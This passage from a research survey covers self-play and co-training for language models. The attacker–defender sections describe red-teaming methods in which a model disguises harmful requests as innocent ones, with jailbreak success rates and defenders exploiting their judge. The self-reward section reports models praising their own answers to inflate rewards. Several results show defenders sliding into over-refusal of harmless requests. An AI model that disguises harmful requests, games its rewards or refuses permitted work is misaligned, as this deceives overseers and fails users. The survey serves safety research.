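| 60% | 60% | Both right | Both right |

The paper emphasizes that pairing enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right, but it equally enlarges the set from which both end up wrong, as the second row illustrates. Averaged over all possible starting points, the two methods are equally accurate. Pairing therefore helps only when the model that is right is also the more confident one on most of the problems where the two disagree.

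The experiments suggest that this is often the case. The strongest version of the method pairs a Qwen model with a Llama model and gives one of them reworded questions, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. All the models trained on mathematics, and these are their averages on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

| | Before training | Own majority vote | Co-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
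| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The method improved on the starting models by 3.0 to 7.9 points. On models that also handle images, it added 1.6 to 4.4 points. It averaged 4 points more than CoMAS in CoMAS's own test setting while using half as many models.

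The evidence that Co-RL beats training with an answer key on all four models is weak. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the answer key scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks. Co-RL scored higher overall mainly because of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 31.3% and the answer-key model scored 24.2%. Each question has four options, so the answer-key model did about as well as guessing.

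The lead over majority voting is better supported. Co-RL trains two models, so the researchers also trained both models separately on their own majority votes and pooled their answers at test time. The Co-RL pairs still did better, by 2.0 to 3.1 points. The difference was much larger late in training. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained alone, their labels became less accurate and their performance collapsed. By the end, the versions trained together scored about 22 points higher on a standard set of 500 math problems.

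### Do different families make different mistakes?

The researchers tested pairs of untrained models on 500 mathematics problems to see how much their errors overlap. For every pair from different families, the share of problems that exactly one model got right was at least 29%. For two models from the same family, or one model sampled twice, that share never exceeded 25%. The most dangerous case is when both models give the same wrong answer, because neither can then correct the other. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer on 1.8% of the problems, while two samples from Qwen2.5-7B did so on 5.2%.

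Mixed pairs also stayed more different during training. At the end, the majority answers of two models agreed on 79.8% of problems when the models came from the same family, 68.4% when they came from different families, and 60.4% when one model also read reworded questions. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less tended to gain more over majority voting (a correlation of 0.88). This doesn't prove that disagreement itself caused the gains, because the model families and question wording changed along with the amount of agreement. It does fit the theory, in which a model learns nothing new from a partner that always agrees with it.

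A weaker partner can still help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained together with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 54.9% when it trained on its own majority vote. It reached 55.8% when the 3B model only supplied labels, so some of the benefit apparently came from both models learning at once.

"Diversity" in these results mostly means that two models disagree. A pair could disagree often even if each model always gave the same answer to a given problem. The paper does show that rewards kept varying within each model's group of attempts, whereas some of the confidence rewards became nearly uniform. So the models trained on disagreement had not settled on a single answer to every problem. But each problem had one correct answer, so some narrowing was desirable. The results are weak evidence of whether this kind of training would keep a model's stories or advice varied.

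### A model that chooses its own reward

In SERL, the model judges which answer is better. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, instead asked Qwen3.5-2B only how much reward it wanted. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and notes that most of the design choices were untested.

The model answered 2,400 prompts, most of them about itself. They included questions on AI risk, its personality and its inner life, along with some moral dilemmas. After each answer, it named a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to go by, and GRPO used that number to compare 16 answers to the same prompt. The reply containing the number earned a reward only for being valid, so nothing directly encouraged the model to name higher numbers. Zhong ran this 60 times, with one of two follow-up prompts:

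- In 30 runs, the prompt told the model that it was being trained, that it could use this chance to shape itself, and asked what reward it wanted to give itself.
- In the other 30, the prompt simply asked what reward it would give its answer.

All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two ended up quite alike. Some models claimed human-like feelings, others expressed bliss or love for the universe, one type wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the answers included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many of the trained models also said they were conscious, which the original always denied, but Zhong found that many of them answered yes to almost any question.

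Some models learned, as Generator, to exploit the Judge by praising their own answers, with lines such as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The Judge reads the answer before choosing a number, so if praise in the answer raises that number even slightly, GRPO makes the praise more common. The model was also a weak grader before training, which left the Judge with little protection against this. When Zhong asked it for a grade 248 times, it gave a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those were a 9.

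These unreliable ratings may also explain why the runs diverged. Random differences in the first few ratings would favor a different style in each run. Because the Generator and Judge share weights, training on that style could then change which styles the Judge rates highly. *CREAM* found a similar process in ordinary self-rewarding, where models learned from their own arbitrary preferences.

The variety in Zhong's title is variety between runs. The 60 models would look just as diverse side by side if each had undergone mode collapse to a different persona, but someone using one of them would then meet only that persona. Within each run, Zhong examined coherence and found the models largely self-consistent from one question to the next. This measures whether a persona is stable, but measuring how many different answers a model gives to the same question would take repeated samples from each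 model, as in Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3.

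## One model as attacker and defender

Safety training is a natural place to try self-play because it already has an attacker and a defender. Red-teamers write prompts to draw harmful replies from a model, and developers then train the model to resist them. Once it does, those prompts reveal few new weaknesses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model both writes the attacks and replies to them, so both roles are Generators. A separate frozen model acts as Judge, so the model being trained does not choose its own reward.

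### The game

Each round has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. It rewrites the request so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious, while keeping the original intent.
3. The defender, which is the same model with a different prompt, replies to the rewritten request.
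4. The Judge, a 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights for both roles.

Both roles reason privately before they write. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing only when it should, and loses the same amounts otherwise. The attacker gets the opposite, which makes the game zero-sum. If both rewards are worth 1 point, the outcomes are:

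| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a small reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns one for preserving the request's intent.

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simpler version of the game. A single reward between −1 and 1 scores each exchange, and the defender tries to raise it while the attacker tries to lower it. Unsafe replies score below 0, and a refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be lower than that. If any prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker would do better by sending only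 that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on the Judge, since a harmful reply that the Judge considers safe satisfies the theorem. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice.

### Training both sides or only one

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker trained alone underwent mode collapse. When GPT-4o sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% used the same one, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number was 4.6. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning. An attacker can keep repeating whatever works against a fixed defender, but repetition becomes less rewarding when the defender learns too. This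 is some of the clearest evidence that co-training can preserve variety, although it concerns the attacks and not the defender's replies.

They also trained only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered | Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
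|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.91% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.51% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 20.99% |
| Defender only, plus supervised training | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.50% |
| Self-play, plus supervised training | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.09% |

Self-play made the model much safer than training the defender alone did, but both methods made it worse at ordinary conversation. Supervised training on answers from the original model restored this ability but made the model somewhat less safe. The comparison is slightly biased toward self-play, because it used about 50% more training samples in the runs without supervised training.

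A defender can also raise its reward by exploiting the Judge. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different Judge, Qwen3Guard. With WildGuard as the evaluator, this model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on the weaknesses of one Judge, though the two classifiers may share errors. However, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns still succeeded against the 14B model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

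### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

The guarantee depends on the assumption that a refusal always scores 0, but this assumption also permits a useless defender. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) considers a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that sends only prompts for which no reply can score above 0. This is an equilibrium because the defender can't raise the score by answering, and the attacker can't lower it by changing its prompts.

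At the other extreme, an ideal defender answers every harmless request helpfully and deals safely with every harmful one. Its attacker also sends only harmful prompts, because harmless ones would give the defender points. The score is again 0, the same as for the defender that refuses everything, even though the two would respond differently to harmless requests.

Self-RedTeam's training partly avoids this problem. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker loses reward if it changes their intent. With the rewards in the table above, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point and an ideal one averages 2. But the defender gains from answering only if it can tell the two kinds of request apart. If the attacker disguised them perfectly, answering everything would average 0, so refusing everything would be better.

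When Liu and colleagues removed Llama-3.1-8B's private reasoning, the share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 93.6% to 52.8%. Without that reasoning, a defender may be less able to recognize that a disguised request is harmless.

### How shared weights could weaken the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that one set of weights can't play both sides properly. Let r be the defender's reward, so that the attacker's is −r. Each role's gradient covers only the text that role writes:

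defender's gradient, d = average of r × ∇ln p(reply)

attacker's gradient, a = −average of r × ∇ln p(attack)

With shared weights, the model moves in the direction a + d. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid attacks it already handles and settles into agreement with itself, instead of finding stronger attacks. When an attack succeeds, one part of the update reinforces the attack while the other counteracts the weakness that let it succeed.

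This description alone doesn't show that sharing is harmful, because an attacker with its own weights would also abandon attacks that fail. The specific effect of sharing appears when only the defender takes a small step of size η. The attacker's average reward then changes by about

η × (a · d − ‖d‖²)

The second term, −‖d‖², is the ordinary effect of facing a better defender, and it would be the same with separate weights. The first term exists only because the weights are shared. If a and d point in partly opposite directions, a · d is negative, and training the defender also makes the model a worse attacker, which reduces the pressure on the defender to improve.

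### One adapter for each role

The remedy in *The Attacker in the Mirror* is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and gives each role its own LoRA adapter. This resembles Agon's paired adapters, except that the roles never rotate. The game and the Judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues compared the methods on three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Size | Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Reasoning and mathematics |
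|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| 3B | Separate adapters | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| 7B | None | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| 7B | Separate adapters | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| 14B | None | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
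| 14B | Separate adapters | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

Separate adapters did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven of the paper's tests of harmful requests at 3B. At 7B, each method did better on three tests and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on five. If sharing weights removed most of the adversarial pressure, separate adapters should help at every size.

The comparison also changes both whether the roles share trained parameters and how much of the model is trained. Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the adapters add only 1% to 3% more parameters. At 3B, Self-RedTeam lost 7 points in reasoning and mathematics, so some of the adapters' advantage may come from changing a small model less. A single adapter shared by both roles would be a closer comparison. Some adapter runs also collapsed into nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks.

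There is better evidence that the adapters produced stronger attackers. GPT-5.4 judged attacks based on 100 harmful requests against the original Qwen models. The Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3B and 9% at 7B, compared with 35% and 24% for the adapter-based attackers. The adapter-based attackers wrote longer attacks with more varied wording, but their attacks were about as similar to one another in meaning as Self-RedTeam's were.

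La Malfa and colleagues then tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender. The separate attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. The researchers took this as evidence that Self-RedTeam's defender is weaker. But the separate attackers also beat the Self-RedTeam attackers by a similar margin against the original models, so stronger attacks could explain the whole difference.

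La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, later ran a cleaner test, using separate adapters for conversations of several turns. On 1,040 harmful goals, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in both roles, the attacks succeeded this often:

| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

Both roles improved, and the defender's improvement held up against the stronger attacker. But nearly half of these goals had appeared in the training data. The defender also refused 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.1%. In a separate test on WildJailbreak, a Gemma defender's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Giving each role its own adapter evidently doesn't stop the defender from becoming too cautious. The paper also proves that if the game contains only harmful requests, a defender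 that refuses everything is at equilibrium with every possible attacker. Two of its authors also worked on Self-RedTeam.

### Measuring the conflict

*Reflections and Fragments* also measured how strongly the two gradients conflict. The researchers had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles before any self-play training and calculated the cosine between the attacker's and defender's gradients for each conversation. A cosine of −1 means that the gradients point in opposite directions, and 0 means that they are at right angles and don't interfere. These are the averages for 250 harmful goals:

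| | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | −0.010 | 90.6° |
| Shared weights, with rewards only for the final verdict | −0.057 | 93.3° |
| Separate adapters, after training | −0.0001 | 90.0° |

When the attacker and defender share weights, their gradients conflict, but only very slightly. The cosine between the two gradients was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers removed the rewards and trained the model only to make each role's text more likely, the cosine became positive, at 0.059, so the opposed rewards caused the conflict. But adding the two gradients cancelled only 0.9% of the squared length of the update.

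The larger figure in the second row may be more relevant to Self-RedTeam, which has one exchange per game and no rewards for partial progress. Even in that row, the gradients are only about 3 degrees from a right angle. The effect might also cancel out within a batch. When the researchers paired the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another, the average cosine was +0.00095, and a large batch contains far more of these mismatched pairs than matched ones.

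The measurement gives little support to the idea that shared weights remove most of the pressure on the defender. It fits better with the 14B results, where Self-RedTeam did well with shared weights. A small conflict could still add up over many updates, and might grow during training. Proposers and solvers often share weights too, though their goals are less directly opposed.

### An attacker that can't win with gibberish

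*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) argues that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whenever the defender gives a bad reply, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded only when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse, so it gains nothing from gibberish. The Judge favors the attack that gets the more compliant reply when the request is harmful, and the attack that makes the defender avoid the question when the request is harmless.

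AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. The attacker writes two versions of each request, the defender gives two replies to each, and the judge chooses the better of each pair without scoring them. Both models learn from these choices through DPO. To make training more stable, a copy of each model that uses a running average of its recent weights writes the training examples.

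The researchers compared several versions on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o judging whether the replies were harmful:

| | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame, with scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame, Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
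| AdvGame, without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

AdvGame's GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, though it still uses separate models and a game that isn't zero-sum. It was only 2 points better on HarmBench, so most of AdvGame's advantage there came from parts of the method other than these two. Training the attacker halved the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak, but comparing replies in pairs and averaging the weights each mattered more. Paulus and colleagues suspect that scores for single replies are easier to exploit. When the Judge scored replies singly, rewards during training looked better but the safety results were worse. Those rewards came from a different Judge, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

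The Qwen model remained useful after AdvGame training. It answered 94.4% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 98.4% after Self-RedTeam training, and scored higher than before training on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame cut harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of disguised harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Self-RedTeam left that share at a similar 72.8%. Changing the attacker's reward didn't fix over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

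OpenAI has applied attacker–defender training on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against several defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it couldn't specialize against one opponent. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing the user's original task, which discouraged them from refusing everything. The researchers then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

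### A partner that gives advice

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, which trains a defender and a feedback model together. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but have separate weights. Instead of training an attacker, WaltzRL uses a fixed collection of attacks and of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The defender replies to each request, and the feedback model labels the reply as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the feedback model finds a fault, it writes advice, and the defender revises its reply. Both models are also deployed together to respond to users.

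A reply earns 1 point if the Judge considers it both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is

(score of the revised reply − score of the first reply) × label

where label is 1 if the feedback model labeled the first reply correctly and 0 if it didn't. If there is no revision, the difference is 0. The possible outcomes are:

| First reply | Feedback model's label | Revised reply | Change in score | Reward |
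|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | Good | +1 | 1 |
| Faulty | Correct | Still faulty | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Correct | None | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Wrong | Faulty | −1 | 0 |

The feedback model therefore earns this reward only when it identifies a fault and its advice leads to a good reply. It can't create faults to correct, because the first reply comes before the advice. Zhang and colleagues meant to penalize advice that makes a reply worse, but multiplying by the label cancels the penalty, as the last row shows.

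Training adds separate rewards for correct labels and correct formatting. In the first stage, the replying model stays frozen while the feedback model learns to label and advise. In the second, both models learn. Most replies are now satisfactory, and the feedback model might learn to approve everything if it were still rewarded for correct labels, so that reward is switched off. Without it, nothing discourages unnecessary criticism. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the feedback model intervened 43.1% of the time after the second stage and 29.9% without that stage, although fewer replies needed correction.

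The method improved both safety and helpfulness. Averaged over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests, the results were:

| | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Before training, with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
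| Two untrained models | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| WaltzRL, replying model frozen throughout | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, feedback model rewarded for the final reply's score | 8.4% | 6.7% |

A safety filter made over-refusal worse because it can only replace a reply with a refusal. A single model trained with WaltzRL's reward, which counts needless refusals as failures, reached 8.6% over-refusal, so most of WaltzRL's reduction in over-refusal didn't require a partner. The partner mainly reduced unsafe replies, from 12.2% to 3.7%, and co-training helped reduce both unsafe replies and over-refusal. Rewarding the feedback model for improving the reply, not just for a good final reply, cut unsafe replies by more than half but slightly increased over-refusal.

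The content of the advice also mattered. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave an untrained model the correct label for its reply and a standard instruction to fix the fault. Unsafe replies fell to 7.0%, but the model still refused 16.6% of harmless requests. Telling a model that it was too cautious may not be enough without explaining why the request is harmless.

WaltzRL's scores on general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed, and the feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests. But all the attacks came from fixed collections, so the results don't show how well the pair would resist an attacker that learns to fool both models.

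## One model that sets and solves its own problems

Most of the methods described so far train on prompts that people or other models supplied. In a proposer–solver loop, the model also writes the tasks. The proposer invents problems, the solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. This removes the need for a dataset, but a bad proposer spoils the data the solver learns from.

### Problems that split the solver's answers

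Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, began with two copies of the same base model and no problems or answers at all. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes mathematics problems.
2. The solver, frozen for now, attempts each problem ten times. Its most common answer becomes the provisional label.
3. GRPO updates the proposer, which earns the most for problems where half of the solver's answers match the label.
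4. The updated proposer writes 8,000 more problems, and the researchers keep those where three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. GRPO updates the solver, which earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

If s is the share of answers that match, the proposer's reward for a problem is

1 − 2 × |s − ½| − (size of its group ÷ size of the batch)

or 0 if that is negative. The part that depends on s is 1 when half the answers match, 0.6 when 70% do and 0 when all of them do. The last term discourages repetition. Problems that share many word sequences form a group, and if a group fills 20% of the batch, each problem in it loses 0.2. R-Zero measures the overlap with BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation.

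Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theoretical bound. If the solver is right with probability a and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the KL divergence between the current solver and the best one is at least a(1 − a)/(2β²). This bound is largest when a is ½. But the loop measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are right. Half the answers may agree because the problem is at the limit of the solver's ability or because it is ambiguous.

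Over three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 49.2 to 54.7 for Qwen3-8B. Solvers trained on problems from an untrained proposer reached 44.4 and 51.9, so training the proposer seems to account for at least half of each model's gain.

The gains did not last. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B for ten rounds. They measured a starting score of 46.2, which rose to a peak of 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth. With that starting score, the gain at the peak is 2.9 points instead of 6.5. By the tenth round, the majority answer was correct on only 2% of the valid problems, so the solver was learning almost entirely from wrong labels.

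### A quality score for open-ended requests

Like other methods that rely on majority voting, R-Zero can't handle open-ended requests. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use a frozen reward model as the Judge instead. One Llama-3.2-3B model plays both roles with different prompts. The proposer writes a request, the solver writes several answers, and the Judge scores them. If V is the average score, then

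solver's advantage for an answer = its score − V

proposer's reward for the request = −V

This game is zero-sum, so the proposer gets the most reward when the solver fails completely. R-Zero's proposer, by contrast, gets no reward for a problem that is far too easy and little for one that is far too hard. The zero-sum reward therefore favors impossible requests, and the published examples move in that direction. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using one scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

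In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. For example, with an older reward model as Judge, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to prevent this. A frozen copy of the original model reads each request and answer and awards up to seven points, two for a clear request and five for a useful, readable answer. If Q is the average quality score, the solver's average reward becomes V + Q and the proposer's becomes −V + Q. Their sum is now 2Q instead of 0, so both roles gain from a sensible exchange. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

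They measured how often the trained models beat the original on AlpacaEval, where the original would win a third of the time against itself and tie another third:

| Starting point | Before self-play | Self-play, no quality score | Self-play with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained with GRPO on a dataset | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

Self-play starting from the original model did about as well as ordinary training on a dataset. The quality score made little difference in that case but mattered more when self-play followed ordinary training. Some of the stability may also come from a better Judge, because Kuba and colleagues switched to a newer reward model after finding that higher scores from the old one didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results with any method.

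The quality score doesn't check facts, either. In the published answer about the submarine, the solver gave the pressure at 100 meters as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

### Filtering tasks or fixing rewards

The quality score changes the reward, but Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that which tasks enter the training data matters more. In their experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. A filter runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program works and gives the same output both times. Without the filter, every readable task enters the training data.

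Each role's reward may or may not depend on the true output. The solver earns either 1 for predicting it correctly or a self-consistency reward, which is the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, which the researchers measure against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed. They also repeated the experiment in a much simpler "twin" language. These are the accuracies for the seven combinations they tested:

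| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
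| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned Python under every reward tested when the filter was on, even when neither role's reward used the true output. Without the filter, all four Python runs fell to almost zero. The filtered runs still had outside help, because the filter supplied a signal from running the programs even when the rewards didn't.

The runs without a filter failed in two ways. One failure occurred when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, and it settled on a self-consistent wrong answer. As with majority voting, this reward stops pushing the model to change once all 16 attempts agree, even if they are wrong. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy reached about 1.0, meaning that its attempts nearly always agreed and were almost never right. Bad tasks can do harm because the solver can agree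 with itself, and so earn a high reward, even on a task that has no definite answer.

The solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the tasks were ambiguous. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, the display of decimals or the random order in which Python stores some data, so a sensible prediction could count as wrong. This ambiguity explains why learning stopped, but it explains less well why accuracy fell so far below its starting point.

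### The deterministic twin

The twin language has 15 operators, and every valid expression outputs exactly one integer, so no task can be ambiguous. Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy, because the language already prevented some of the problems the filter is meant to catch. The solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so solvers can converge on a self-consistent wrong answer even when every task is clear.

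The twin test had only 150 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be noise, but the rises from 0.53 to about 0.60 are less certain. The twin results also qualify the claim that no reward is enough without a filter, because a reward based on the truth did prevent collapse there, though it didn't clearly improve the model.

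### A truthful proposer and a faster collapse

Pu and colleagues claim that giving the proposer access to the truth can make training collapse sooner, an effect they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Among their unfiltered Python runs that rewarded the solver for agreement, the one whose proposer used the true output collapsed in fewer steps. They attribute this to the proposer's clean, well-structured programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

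The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from comparing two runs that both ended near zero, and on the twin task the solver paired with the truth-checked proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which implies that clean tasks should slow the collapse. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer the truth doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on it.

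### A leaky filter

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a random share of the programs that failed the check. They used the combination in which neither reward used true outputs. When 5% of the failing programs got through, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new Python tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

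A test that also included other kinds of task would have hidden this failure. With a 40% leak, the model still scored 0.329 on such a test, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. The score fell below that level only with a 70% leak. The gap in training was a much earlier warning sign, but measuring it requires the true outputs.

The researchers also tried using a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict filter. They conclude that relaxing the filter hurts even a model that has already stabilized. But a run with a 5% leak from the beginning scored 0.668 late in training, so the large drop after a later leak is odd. Differences between runs may explain part of it.

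Even with the strict filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. It improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused old tasks. In the late stages, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. Admitting more broken tasks didn't help, so the proposer needed to find new valid ones.

### Problems with no valid answer

A mathematics problem in words can't be checked by running it, so R-Zero filters problems by how much the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues expected this to remove ambiguous problems, which often produce very low agreement. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the filter did the opposite. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 200 of R-Zero's problems from each round. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was only 27.6% among the fifth-round problems that passed the filter. This is probably because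 the filter also removes problems with high agreement, so it rejects clear, easy problems and keeps contradictory ones that split the solver's answers.

The researchers tested whether invalid problems do harm by training Qwen3-4B on two different sets of 1,273 problems. Both sets included the same 766 valid problems. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the unrepaired set, and the lower score was hardly better than before training.

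R-Quest teaches the solver to reject invalid problems. The solver first trains on 1,943 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled, with a reward for answering the valid ones correctly and writing "INVALID" for the rest. During self-play, the solver checks each new problem nine times. If it rejects the problem in most of those checks, the proposer receives a negative reward and the problem stays out of the training data. R-Quest also penalizes repeated problems.

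Over ten rounds, R-Quest's score rose to 51.9, and at least 94.5% of the proposer's problems were valid from the fourth round on. Performance collapsed late in the run without the validity check. Removing the repetition check caused a gentler decline, and performance stayed above the starting level. Freezing the Judge, the model that checks validity, lowered the best score reached within five rounds from 51.6 to 49.9, which suggests that training the Judge helped. But the solver still received outside correction, because a tenth of its training data in every round came from the labeled set.

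### Different wording, same skill

A valid problem teaches little if the solver has seen it many times before. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe a "diversity illusion", in which problems look varied but exercise the same skill. They found three forms of it among generated problems:

- **New phrasing.** "Find the number of ways" to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent becomes "How many ways can you" arrange them.
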